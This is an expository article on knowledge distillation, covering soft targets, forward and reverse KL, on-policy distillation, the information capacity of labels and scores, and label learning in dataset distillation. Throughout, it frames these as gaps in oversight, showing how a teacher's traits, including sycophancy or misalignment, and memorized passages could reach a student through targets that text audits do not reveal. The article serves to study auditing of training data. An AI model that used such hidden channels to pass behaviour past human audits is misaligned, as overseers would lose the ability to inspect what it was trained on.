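# What soft targets teach a model that its inputs do not show

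## Inputs, targets and what an overseer can read

A soft target is a training signal that gives a probability to every possible answer, whereas an ordinary label names only one. Developers usually get soft targets by running an existing model, the teacher, on some data. They then train a new model, the student, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. This technique, called distillation, began as a way to make small models nearly as accurate as large ones. Some developers of large language models now also use it to pass on conversational manner and safety behaviour. This matters for oversight because reading the training text does not show a person the probabilities.

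### The parts of a training example

A neural network learns from pairs of inputs and targets. The input is what the network receives before it predicts, and the target is what training pushes its output towards on that input. In image classification, the input might be a photograph of a dog and the target the class "dog", chosen from a fixed list of classes. For a language model, the input is text, such as the question "Is my plan good?", and the target is the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A loss function measures how far the output is from the target, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss.

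Take a classifier with only three classes: dog, cat and car. For each photograph its last layer produces three raw numbers, the logits, which can have any size and sign. The softmax function turns logits $z_i$ into probabilities $q_i$ that add up to one:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities. For one photograph of a dog, the table gives invented numbers for a teacher's logits, the targets one could make from them, and the current outputs of two students.

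| | Dog | Cat | Car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher's logits | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Soft target, $T=1$ | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| Soft target, $T=2$ | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Student A's output | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Student B's output | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

A hard label is a target that names one answer, so it puts probability 1 on "dog" and 0 on everything else. The usual loss for both kinds of target is the cross-entropy between the target $q$ and the student's output $p$:

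$$H(q,p) = -\sum_i q_i \ln p_i$$

With the hard label, only the "dog" term contributes to the loss. Both students therefore have a loss of $-\ln 0.80 = 0.22$, even though A's main alternative to "dog" is "cat" and B's is "car". With the soft target at $T=1$, the loss is 0.41 for A and 0.67 for B.

Part of that loss is uncertainty in the target itself, which no student can remove. Subtracting it leaves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions match:

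$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \parallel p) = \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i} = H(q,p) - H(q)$$

The target's entropy $H(q)$ is 0.38 here, so the divergence is 0.03 for A and 0.29 for B. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that minimizing cross-entropy is equivalent to minimizing this "forward" KL divergence, because the teacher is fixed and its entropy is therefore constant. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives the reverse KL divergence, which weights errors by the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. It is 0.04 for A and 0.68 for B, because it penalizes B more heavily for putting 18% on an answer to which the teacher gives almost no probability.

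For the same photograph and the same correct answer, hard and soft targets can push a student's logit in opposite directions. At $T=1$ the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit is $p_i - q_i$, and training moves the logit in the opposite direction. For student B, the hard label pushes the "cat" logit slightly down, because "cat" is a wrong answer like any other, while the soft target pushes it up, and by more than it pushes up the "dog" logit.

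### How distillation began

In 2006 Rich Caruana and two colleagues compressed an ensemble, a group of models that predict jointly, into a single small model by training the small one to match the ensemble's logits. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, generalized the method and called it "distillation". They trained on soft targets at a raised temperature $T$ and showed that this approaches matching logits when $T$ is very high. If student logits $z_i$ and teacher logits $v_i$ each average zero over $N$ classes, the gradient approaches $(z_i - v_i)/(NT^2)$, so training moves the student's logits toward the teacher's.

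Hinton, Vinyals and Dean argued that the probabilities of wrong answers carry knowledge. Ordinary training rewards a network only for the right answer, but as a side effect the network assigns a probability to every wrong answer, and some of these are far larger than others. A network is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is many times more likely to do that than to mistake the car for a carrot. Ratios like this reflect how the network generalizes. In their slides, *Dark knowledge*, an ensemble shown a picture of a dog outputs 0.9 for dog, 0.1 for cat, one in a million for cow and one in a billion for car. At temperature 1 the last two probabilities hardly affect the loss, but raising the temperature makes them large enough for a student to learn from.

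The experiments used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. A large network trained with heavy regularization and on images shifted by up to two pixels made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network trained without either made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made 74. Its own training images contained no shifted digits, so whatever it learned from the shifting came through the soft targets.

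Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still classified 877 of the 1,010 test 3s correctly. Most of its errors came from a bias term for the class "3" that was much too low, and after the researchers raised it by hand, the student got 98.6% of the 3s right. (They chose the size of the correction on the test set, so the 98.6% is somewhat optimistic.) When the student trained only on images of 7s and 8s, its error rate over all ten digits was 13.2% after a similar correction. The student had never received an image of a 3, but every soft target included a probability for "3" from a teacher that had seen thousands of 3s. A person looking through the student's images would have concluded that it could not recognize a 3.

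Soft targets also helped when training data was scarce. A speech-recognition model trained with hard labels on 3% of a dataset peaked at 44.5% accuracy on short frames of audio. When trained on the same 3% with soft targets from a model that had learned from the full dataset, it reached 57.0%, close to the 58.9% of the model that supplied the targets.

### What the text of a language model's training data shows

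Language models add a complication that is easy to miss. In an image dataset the input and the label are different things. In text they are the same tokens at different moments. Language models learn by treating each token as the label for the tokens before it, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, explain. Suppose a model trains on the answer "It needs work" to the question above, and suppose a teacher has supplied probabilities as well (the numbers are again invented):

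| Input | Hard label | Soft target, two largest entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is my plan good? | It | It 0.50, Yes 0.45 |
| Is my plan good? It | needs | needs 0.60, looks 0.30 |
| Is my plan good? It needs | work | work 0.80, detail 0.10 |

"It" is the target in the first row and part of the input in the second. Anyone who reads the finished sentence has therefore read all the inputs and all the hard labels. The third column does not appear in the text. Here it shows that the teacher came close to opening with "Yes", which an overseer would want to know. Another teacher might have given "Yes" a probability of 0.01 and produced the same sentence.

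The hidden column is also by far the largest. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, brought distillation to neural machine translation with a vocabulary of 50,000 words for English and German, so a soft target there has about 50,000 entries at each position where the text has one word. They compared two methods. In word-level distillation the student matches the teacher's probabilities at every position $t$, with $x$ the source sentence and $y_{<t}$ the translation so far:

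$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \sum_{k} q(k \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \ln p(k \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In sequence-level distillation, the teacher writes a translation and the student trains on that text as if a person had written it. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the two methods soft and hard distillation. Hard distillation doesn't need the teacher's probabilities, so it is the usual choice for a developer who can only reach the teacher through a commercial interface. In the notation above, the soft target becomes a hard label on the token the teacher produced.

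Replacing the teacher's probabilities with text it generates loses some information, but less than one might expect. If the teacher draws its tokens at random from its own probabilities, the average hard-label loss over many draws equals the soft-target loss. Sampled text is therefore a noisy version of the probabilities, and enough of it can in principle reveal them, though a single text cannot. Kim and Rush searched for the teacher's most probable translation and found that it held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability for German to English. Even so, training on teacher text gave better English-to-German translations than matching probabilities word by word, so a target with more information does not always give better accuracy.

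In the examples so far, the student learns from text that someone else wrote. This is called off-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for it. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares off-policy distillation to watching a grandmaster play from positions a novice will rarely reach, and on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade each of the novice's own moves.

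For an overseer this changes what the text is. The student's tokens are no longer hard labels, because training may push the student away from them. In a common version of the method, the signal for each token is

$$r_t = \ln \frac{\text{teacher's probability of the token}}{\text{student's probability of the token}}$$

If the student opens with "Yes" at probability 0.6 and the teacher gives "Yes" only 0.2, then $r_t$ is about −1.1 and the update makes "Yes" less likely. If the teacher had given it 0.9, the update would have made "Yes" more likely, even though the text would be the same.

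Recent language models use this in practice. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that learned from seven specialist teachers using only the teacher's probability for each sampled token, although the developers' software could handle the whole vocabulary. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using the full vocabulary because it gives steadier gradients and a more faithful copy. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) does the same because full logits preserve alternatives that a single sample from the teacher would hide. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is the case closest to alignment. Its developers trained an "alignment expert" for helpfulness, safety and conversational behaviour, then merged it with a second expert into one student. The merge used full-vocabulary probabilities on text that the student had written, so the alignment expert contributed no text at that stage.

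### Scores, preference labels and three kinds of audit

Some training signals score or compare outputs instead of giving a label or a probability for the next token. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes the two usual ways to turn behaviour into a signal for alignment. Developers fine-tune a model on demonstrations, which are example answers for it to reproduce, or they collect preference labels, which mark the better of two outputs. They can use preference labels directly in a loss or to train a reward model, which gives any new output a score. A reward model is one type of judge, a model that scores or ranks the student's outputs during training. Scores and preference labels act as targets here because they determine which way training pushes the student, but they contain no answer for it to copy.

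An overseer can check training data at three depths. An input-only audit covers the prompts or examples without their targets. For a language model, that means only the prompts, even though each response token later becomes input too. A text audit covers prompts and responses. A target audit also covers the probabilities or scores and the model that produced them.

| Supervision | Who produces the target | Input-only audit | Text audit | Target audit |
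| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed labels | Human annotators, or whoever wrote the original text | Hidden | Visible | Visible, with its origin |
| Sampled teacher text | A teacher model that writes responses | Hidden | Tokens visible, their probabilities hidden | Visible, with the teacher |
| Teacher probabilities | A teacher model, on text by any author | Hidden | Hidden | Visible, with the teacher |
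| Scores or preference labels | Human raters, a reward model or another judge | Hidden | Responses visible, verdicts hidden | Visible, with the judge |

### Behaviour other than accuracy

The early distillation experiments measured accuracy, by counting test errors or scoring translations against reference texts. Two equally accurate models can still differ widely in alignment-relevant behaviour. This includes a model's preferences (what it favours when several answers would do), its honesty (whether its statements fit the information it has), sycophancy (a habit of flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and refusal (which requests it declines). It also includes misalignment, which in the broadest sense is behaviour that serves ends the developers did not intend and would reject.

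A student learned to recognize a 3 without seeing one, which makes it plausible that traits such as sycophancy could pass to a student in the same way. It doesn't prove this, because a soft target has an entry for each digit class but none for sycophancy. Stronger evidence comes from work on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data whose content has nothing to do with the trait. To test how much of a trained model's behaviour, especially its preferences and misalignment, comes from the targets rather than the inputs, researchers can hold the inputs fixed while changing the source of the targets, and then do the reverse.

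## How much a hard label, a probability vector and a score can carry

When the inputs are fixed, changing the targets can change what a model learns only by changing the training update. A short derivation shows exactly how the update depends on the targets, and what a student gains from the teacher's whole distribution compared with tokens sampled from it.

### The training update

For a student with logits $z$ and output probabilities $p$, and a target $q$ whose entries add up to one, substituting the softmax at temperature 1 into the cross-entropy gives

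$$H(q,p) = \ln \sum_j e^{z_j} - \sum_i q_i z_i$$

Differentiating with respect to one logit gives $p_i - q_i$, the gradient used earlier for the photograph of a dog. But training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ and moves logits only indirectly. For an input $x$, let $J(x)$ be the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each possible answer and one column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which that answer's logit rises as that weight increases. By the chain rule the gradient with respect to the weights is $J(x)^\top (p - q)$, and a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ is

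$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, J(x)^\top (q - p)$$

Each row of $J(x)$ corresponds to one answer and gives the direction in weight space that raises that answer's logit fastest. The training step adds these directions, each multiplied by its $q_i - p_i$. The directions and $p$ depend on the input and the current weights, and the target affects the step only through $q$. For a given input and set of weights, changing the target therefore changes only how much each direction contributes to the step.

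For student B and the dog photograph, the hard label gives multipliers of 0.20, −0.02 and −0.18 for dog, cat and car. The soft target gives 0.079, 0.099 and −0.178. Both targets combine the same three directions, but in different proportions. The multipliers always add to zero, so with $K$ answers a target can vary the step in $K-1$ independent ways.

In a single-layer network $z = Wx$, where $x$ is a list of pixel brightnesses, the weight from pixel $j$ to class $i$ changes by $\eta (q_i - p_i) x_j$. A black pixel has $x_j = 0$, so no target can change its weights, but the target can raise or lower the weights from a lit pixel. In a deeper network, the directions in which the weights can move also depend on all the other weights, so the same input and target can change two networks differently.

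### A sampled token and the whole distribution

As mentioned earlier, hard labels sampled from the teacher give the same loss on average as its soft target. The same is true of the update. Suppose the teacher samples token $a$ from its probabilities $q$ at temperature 1, and write $e_a$ for the hard label with 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere. The average of $e_a$ is $q$ and the update is linear in the target, so

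$$\mathbb{E}\left[\eta \, J(x)^\top (e_a - p)\right] = \eta \, J(x)^\top (q - p)$$

On the same context, then, a soft target gives the student the same average training signal as sampled tokens, without the sampling noise. This holds only if the teacher samples from its unaltered probabilities. It fails under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. In the earlier example, where the teacher gave "It" a probability of 0.50 and "Yes" 0.45, greedy decoding produces "It" every time, so the student is never trained towards "Yes".

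Storing full distributions for a trillion tokens of text with Llama 3's vocabulary would take 128 petabytes, so Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) looked for a smaller substitute in *Sparse Logit Sampling*. They proved that any unbiased sampling scheme preserves the expected gradient at the logits, then measured gradients on one batch for a model with 300 million parameters. With an average of 12 distinct sampled tokens per position, the gradient was within 4° of the full-distribution gradient and had the same length. With the teacher's 12 most probable tokens, it was 58° off and 2.4 times as long. Even with the top 300 tokens, it was 30° off.

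The derivation explains why keeping only the top tokens does so badly. If the retained entries add up to $M < 1$, the gradient is $M p_i - q_i$ for each retained token and $M p_i$ for each discarded one, which pushes the discarded tokens towards zero. The student's probability for each retained token settles at $q_i / M$. If the retained tokens hold 90% of the probability, the student learns to give 0.50 to a token that the teacher gave 0.45.

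Sampling noise can still be large. Suppose that in some context an ordinary model gives a word a probability of exactly 1.0%, and a teacher with an unusual preference gives it 1.2%. How many samples would it take to tell them apart? Take a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.010 \times 0.990} + 0.84\sqrt{0.012 \times 0.988}}{0.002}\right)^2 \approx 20{,}500$$

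In that many samples, the word would appear about 246 times instead of 205, with a standard deviation of about 15. A single probability vector contains the value 0.012 itself.

No real dataset repeats one context 20,500 times. But a student can pool evidence across contexts if the teacher's preference shifts many of them in ways that push the student's weights in the same direction.

Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, worked out how fast the error falls with each kind of target. They considered $|S|$ possible inputs, $|A|$ possible answers and $n$ examples. They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the student's and the teacher's probabilities, averaged over inputs. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the best achievable worst-case error is:

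| What the student receives with each input | Worst-case error |
| --- | --- |
| A sampled label | $\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert/n}$ |
| A sampled label and the teacher's probability for it | $\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert/n$ |
| The full distribution | $\lvert S\rvert/n$ |

Cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many sampled labels, but only ten times as many full distributions. The last row also does not depend on the number of possible answers, which matters a great deal when there are 50,000. These rates apply to a learner that treats every input separately. A neural network generalizes from one input to others, so the gap may be much smaller in practice.

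Extra information can also do harm if the loss function uses it badly. Zhao and Zhu showed that weighting each sampled label's cross-entropy by the teacher's probability trains the student to match the squares of the teacher's probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. If the teacher gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the student learns 0.69 and 0.31, however much data it trains on.

### Capacity in bits and dimensions

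Pythia-160M, a small open language model, has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. Naming one of them conveys at most $\log_2 50{,}304 = 15.6$ bits, and only when all tokens are equally likely. In general, the limit is the entropy of the token. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 2.75 nats, or 4.0 bits, per token on web text for a much larger Pythia model. If a model's probabilities are accurate, its average entropy equals its loss, so a token sampled from a model with this loss carries about 4 bits. Most of this reflects random sampling rather than information about the teacher. In the 1.2% word example, each sample from the teacher gives on average about 0.0003 bits of evidence about which of the two models produced it.

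A full probability vector for Pythia-160M has 50,304 entries that add up to one, which would leave 50,303 free to vary. The model's architecture allows far fewer. Its last layer computes every logit from an internal vector $h$ of 768 numbers, the model's hidden width, using a fixed matrix $W$:

$$z = W h, \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{50{,}304 \times 768}$$

All the model's possible logit vectors therefore lie in a space of at most 768 dimensions. Someone who had $W$ could in general reconstruct the whole distribution from 769 suitably chosen probabilities (the extra one accounts for the softmax's normalizing constant). At 16 bits per number, $h$ takes up 12,288 bits, still about 3,000 times the 4 bits of a typical sampled token.

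A student has the same bottleneck. If the student is Pythia-160M, the signal that reaches the layers below the last one is $W^\top (q - p)$, which has 768 entries no matter how many the target has.

Scores are much smaller. In a common form of training on scores, the student writes a response and the update is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, A \sum_t J(x_t)^\top (e_{a_t} - p_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the text before token $t$, $a_t$ is the token the student wrote and $A$, the advantage, measures how far the response's score is above or below average. Apart from $A$, this is the hard-label update, with the student's own response as the labels. The response determines the direction of the step. The score only determines its size and whether training moves the student towards the response or away from it.

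*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes how GRPO, a widely used method, sets the advantage $A$. GRPO scores each response in a group answering the same prompt as correct or incorrect, then subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, every token in those two gets an advantage of 1.73 and every token in the other six gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the scores provide no training signal. In the paper's experiment with a small model trained this way on mathematics problems, more than half the batches gave no such signal within 100 steps.

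The table gives upper limits, assuming 16-bit numbers and Pythia-160M as the teacher where there is one.

| Target | Supplied once per | Most it can carry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampled token | Token position | 15.6 bits, and typically far less |
| Full probability vector | Token position | 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits |
| Score from a reward model | Response | 1 number, or 16 bits |
| Correct/incorrect mark | Response | 1 bit |
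| Preference label | Pair of responses | 1 bit |

A response may run to thousands of tokens, so a preference label carries far less information per token than a probability vector. Preference labels can still change a model's character, because picking one trait out of a thousand takes only 10 bits. Any single comparison reveals almost nothing, but if a judge consistently favours flattery, many comparisons push the student the same way. One bit per comparison is too little to convey detail quickly, such as the exact probability of thousands of words. A score can also only strengthen or weaken responses that the student has written, so it is limited to what the student already does some of the time.

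### Regularization as a rival explanation

A vector that could carry 12,288 bits may not convey anything useful. A student can also do better with soft targets without learning anything specific from its teacher, because soft targets act as regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training examples too closely. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the logits move apart without limit. Any softer target prevents this, whatever its content.

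Label smoothing does this with no teacher at all. It mixes the hard label $y$ with an equal share for each of the $K$ classes:

$$q_i = (1 - \varepsilon)\, y_i + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

For the dog photograph with $\varepsilon = 0.12$, the target becomes 0.92 for dog and 0.04 each for cat and car. If this target helped a student as much as a teacher's probabilities did, the benefit would not come from the resemblance between dogs and cats.

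In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained students with the same architecture as their teachers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The students usually beat the teachers. For a sharper test, they kept the largest probability in each soft target in place and shuffled the rest among the other classes. The shuffled target is exactly as soft as the original, but its second-largest probability may now belong to "bridge" instead of "cat". In another variant, they used only hard labels and gave more weight to examples on which the teacher was more confident.

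| Network | Teacher's error (%) | Full soft targets | Shuffled soft targets | Weighted hard labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.43 | 17.42 |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.84 | 17.16 |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.34 | 17.12 |

Shuffling preserved between about a quarter and three fifths of the improvement, and the rest depended on which wrong classes got the probability. These differences are small, since 0.26 percentage points is 26 of the 10,000 test images. Confidence weighting helped two of the networks and hurt the largest. *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation* (2020) tested confidence weighting further on the ten-class CIFAR-10 by shuffling the weights among examples or replacing them with random numbers, and concluded that the teacher's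 confidence was not an effective ingredient.

Other work from this period gave mixed evidence on whether softness alone explains why soft targets help. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (2019), a poorly trained teacher, much less accurate than its student, still improved the student significantly. A version with no teacher improved accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, by up to 0.65%. However, in one comparison in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), every distilled student beat a student trained with label smoothing. Teachers trained with label smoothing were more accurate but produced worse students. That is hard to explain if softness is all that matters, and easier to explain if smoothing erases the differences between wrong answers that a student would otherwise learn from.

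The largest test so far separates accuracy from resemblance to the teacher. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 models on images, audio and text. As a control they replaced the teacher's probabilities with a uniform distribution, which they show is equivalent to label smoothing. On photographs of house numbers, students with the uniform target reached 95.7% accuracy, against 95.4% with a real teacher and 95.2% with neither. On TinyImageNet, with teachers trained on randomly altered images, the best figures were 65.7%, 64.4% and 64.0%. (The uniform target has to have a modest weight in the loss. At a weight of 0.9, accuracy on TinyImageNet fell to 40.0%.)

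Regularization therefore explains the accuracy results very well. But the same TinyImageNet students also became more like their teacher. They disagreed with it on 13.6% of test images, compared with 19.6% for models trained independently from the same initial weights and 19.5% for the closest uniform-target students. Agreement rose most on images that the teacher got wrong, by about 12 percentage points. Some of that imbalance is probably a ceiling effect, since competent models already tend to agree where the teacher is right. Still, a uniform distribution contains no information about which mistakes a particular teacher makes, so regularization cannot explain why students share them. Mason-Williams and colleagues also altered a teacher to make one particular error, and distillation passed it on. In other settings, including TinyImageNet with ordinary teachers, the extra resemblance was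 close to zero.

### What students do with the extra information

A language model usually assigns most of its probability to a few tokens. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, Ghita and Desai (2026) distilled Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-1.7B using only the teacher's 15 most probable tokens out of 151,936, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to one. Those 15 tokens had at least 99% of the probability at 93% of positions. The students scored 47.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 47.4% for students trained using the full vocabulary. However, their disagreement with the teacher's complete distribution increased.

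Only so many tokens could be left out of the targets. Qwen3 marks the start and end of its reasoning with special tokens, which Ghita and Desai had to add back to make generation more stable. For the Nemotron Nano family, 131 tokens were enough, but students trained on 13 or 26 failed to close their reasoning.

This seems to conflict with the poor gradients that Anshumann and colleagues got from top tokens. When they trained language models from scratch, a student trained on the teacher's top 12 tokens had a higher loss than one with no teacher (2.87 against 2.81), while a student trained on 12 sampled tokens matched the full distribution at 2.75. A larger run suggests how both findings can be true. The top-12 student again had a higher loss than the student with no teacher (2.50 against 2.37), but it scored better on benchmark tasks (56.6 against 55.6). Low-probability tokens matter for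 reproducing the teacher's distribution and much less for answering test questions. Equal benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that two students have learned the same things from a teacher.

Three experiments from 2026 compare full distributions with single tokens directly, and their results are mixed.

| Experiment | Measure | Full distribution | Single tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
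| Zhao and colleagues | AIME 2025, solved within 8 attempts | 84.1% | 82.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues | HMMT 2025, solved within 8 attempts | 60.0% | 57.3% |
| Gou and colleagues | Average score on six text-adventure games | 43.4 | 43.1 |
| Gou and colleagues | Share of the teacher's advantage retained | 82.0% | 84.2% |
| Borkar and colleagues | Training passages memorized | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Borkar and colleagues | Passages memorized only through the teacher | 18 | 50 |

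The mathematics results come from self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model with the solution in its prompt. The full distribution scored higher on both contests, but by less than one problem out of about 30 on each. The comparison also changes the divergence as well as the sampling noise. Training on tokens sampled by the student, using the teacher's log-probability ratio, follows the reverse KL divergence on average, whereas the method's standard full-vocabulary loss was the forward KL. This choice matters even when both losses use the full vocabulary, since a smaller model reached 43.9% on AIME 2025 with forward KL and 37.5% with reverse KL after 50 steps.

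*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the sampling argument. The teacher played text-adventure games with a record of earlier attempts in its prompt, and the students had to learn to play without the record. One student trained on the tokens the teacher sampled while playing, and another trained on the teacher's full distributions at the same positions. Their average scores were almost equal, and the student trained on sampled tokens retained slightly more of the teacher's advantage in five of the six games. The derivation predicts near-equal results when the contexts match and there are enough samples for the noise to average out.

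Borkar and colleagues measured verbatim memorization instead of skill. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web passages and distilled it into a 1.4-billion-parameter student. A passage counted as memorized if the student, given its first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. Soft and hard distillation gave the same overall memorization rate, well below the 0.17% for a model of the student's size trained directly on the passages. The two methods differed on passages that the teacher had memorized but the directly trained model had not. The hard-distilled student memorized 50 of these and the soft-distilled student 18, a difference the paper reports as a factor of 2.7.

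Here the hard targets, which carry less information, passed on more of what was specific to the teacher. The counts are small, and the hard targets were greedy continuations, so they differ from the soft targets in their average as well as in their noise. When a teacher has memorized a passage, greedy decoding reproduces it word for word, and the student trains on every token with a target probability of 1. The soft-distilled student received probabilities flattened at a temperature of 2, and raising the temperature reduced memorization. Tokens sampled at temperature 1 on the same passages would have isolated the effect of sampling.

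## Same examples, different labels: evidence from classifiers

Many experiments that hold the images fixed and change only the labels come from research on dataset distillation, which compresses the training data rather than the model. The goal is a small training set that trains a model almost as well as the large original. For years researchers concentrated on synthesizing better images, but much of their success turned out to come from the labels.

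### Random photographs with better labels

Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation*, drew photographs at random from TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, instead of synthesizing images. They trained students on these photographs with labels from several sources, including "experts" (teachers trained on the whole dataset), an ensemble that averages the logits of ten experts, and labels learned by gradient descent.

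| Labels on the photographs | 1 image per class | 10 images per class | 50 images per class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard labels | 1.6% | 7.3% | 20.7% |
| One expert's soft labels | 7.6% | 27.2% | 35.6% |
| Ensemble's soft labels | 8.7% | 30.1% | 39.3% |
| Learned labels | 13.5% | 25.0% | – |

Guessing would score 0.5%, and the same kind of network reaches 38.5% when trained on the full dataset. A student trained on ten photographs per class with the ensemble's labels did better than one trained on fifty per class with hard labels. Soft labels also helped on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. With ten images per class, hard labels gave 3.9% and one expert's soft labels gave 23.9%. Qin and colleagues estimate that on TinyImageNet, it takes about six times as many images with hard labels to match the results from expert labels.

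The extra knowledge still came from images, but only the expert had trained on them. With one photograph per class, the student received 200 photographs with 200 probabilities each, and whatever it learned about the rest of the dataset had to come from those 40,000 probabilities.

A less accurate expert can produce better labels for training a student. With one image per class, the best labels came from an expert that had stopped training after 11 epochs (passes through the data) and was only 19.2% accurate. Its label for one photograph of a German shepherd gave the highest probability, just 2%, to "bison". That would be wrong as a hard label, but the soft label was part of the set that trained the best student. With ten images per class, the best expert had trained for 50 epochs, by which time "German shepherd" had the highest probability. Raising the temperature of a later expert's labels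 made them softer but did not make them as useful as the earlier expert's, so the benefit depended on which classes shared the probability, not on softness alone.

Qin and colleagues repeated Hinton's experiment with the missing 3s and added the opposite case. First they removed all the photographs of one class but left its entry in the soft labels of every other photograph. Accuracy on that class fell only a little. Then they kept the class's photographs and their labels but set the class's entry to zero in the labels of all other photographs. With one image per class, accuracy on the class fell to 0%, and it only began to catch up at fifty images per class. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of labels over images, because a target of zero is not neutral. By the update rule derived earlier, it pushes the student away from the class on every photograph labeled that way. The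 first case, where the photographs were removed, does not have this problem.

### Learning the labels themselves

A label is a list of numbers, so gradient descent can adjust it like a network's weights, and it need not come from a person or a teacher. In *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation*, Sucholutsky and Schonlau (2019) optimized synthetic images and their labels together. They trained a small network to 96% accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits with ten of these images, and to almost 92% with five, even though five hard labels could cover only half of the digits.

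The student reaches both figures only if it starts from the exact weights used to optimize the data. With random starting weights, even 100 images gave only about 83%. Sucholutsky and Schonlau attribute this to the optimized data containing information about the starting weights as well as the digits.

Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales (2020), in *Flexible Dataset Distillation*, kept real images fixed and learned only the labels. Write $\tilde{x}$ for a fixed image, $\tilde{y}$ for its adjustable label, and $(x, y)$ for an example from the dataset that the student should master. The student first takes an ordinary training step on the fixed image:

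$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}; \theta)$$

The method then measures the updated student's loss on the real example, works out how that loss depends on the label through the training step, and corrects the label:

$$\tilde{y} \leftarrow \tilde{y} - \beta \nabla_{\tilde{y}} L(x, y; \theta')$$

These two steps alternate many times. Whenever the student stops improving, the method resets it to new random weights so the labels do not become tied to one starting point. At the end, a new student trains from scratch on the fixed images and their learned labels.

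For a one-layer model with two classes, the label's gradient has a simple form, where $\sigma$ turns the model's output into a probability:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde{y}} = \alpha \left(\sigma(\theta'^\top x) - y\right) x^\top \tilde{x}$$

The bracket is the student's error on the real example, and $x^\top \tilde{x}$ measures how similar the two images are. If the student gives the right class for $x$ too low a probability, the label on $\tilde{x}$ moves towards that class, and moves further when the images are more alike. The learned label therefore comes to reflect how much the fixed image resembles each class in the other dataset.

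The fixed images therefore need not belong to any of the classes. Bohdal and colleagues took handwritten English letters and learned labels for them that would teach a model to recognize ten classes of cursive Japanese characters. Students trained only on the letters classified the Japanese characters with 34% accuracy when the training set had ten letters and 64% when it had 500. Guessing would give 10%. The character "ya" has no English counterpart, but a student could learn it from letters such as X and R, whose labels gave it some weight. Someone who audited only the inputs in this training set would find only English handwriting.

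Regularization does not explain results like these well. With ten real images from CIFAR-10, one per class, hard labels gave 14.3% accuracy, label smoothing 13.2% and learned labels 25.7%. The content of the labels matters much more when the student trains on very few images than it did in the large-dataset experiments, where a uniform target often did as well as a real teacher.

Qin and colleagues learned labels without training an expert, and the results closely resembled the labels from an expert ensemble stopped early. They conclude that informative labels require expert knowledge. The similarity between the two methods' labels doesn't establish this, because a third method might produce informative labels without expert knowledge. At one image per class, students scored 13.5% with the learned labels and 8.7% with the ensemble's, so the remaining differences between the labels helped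 the student.

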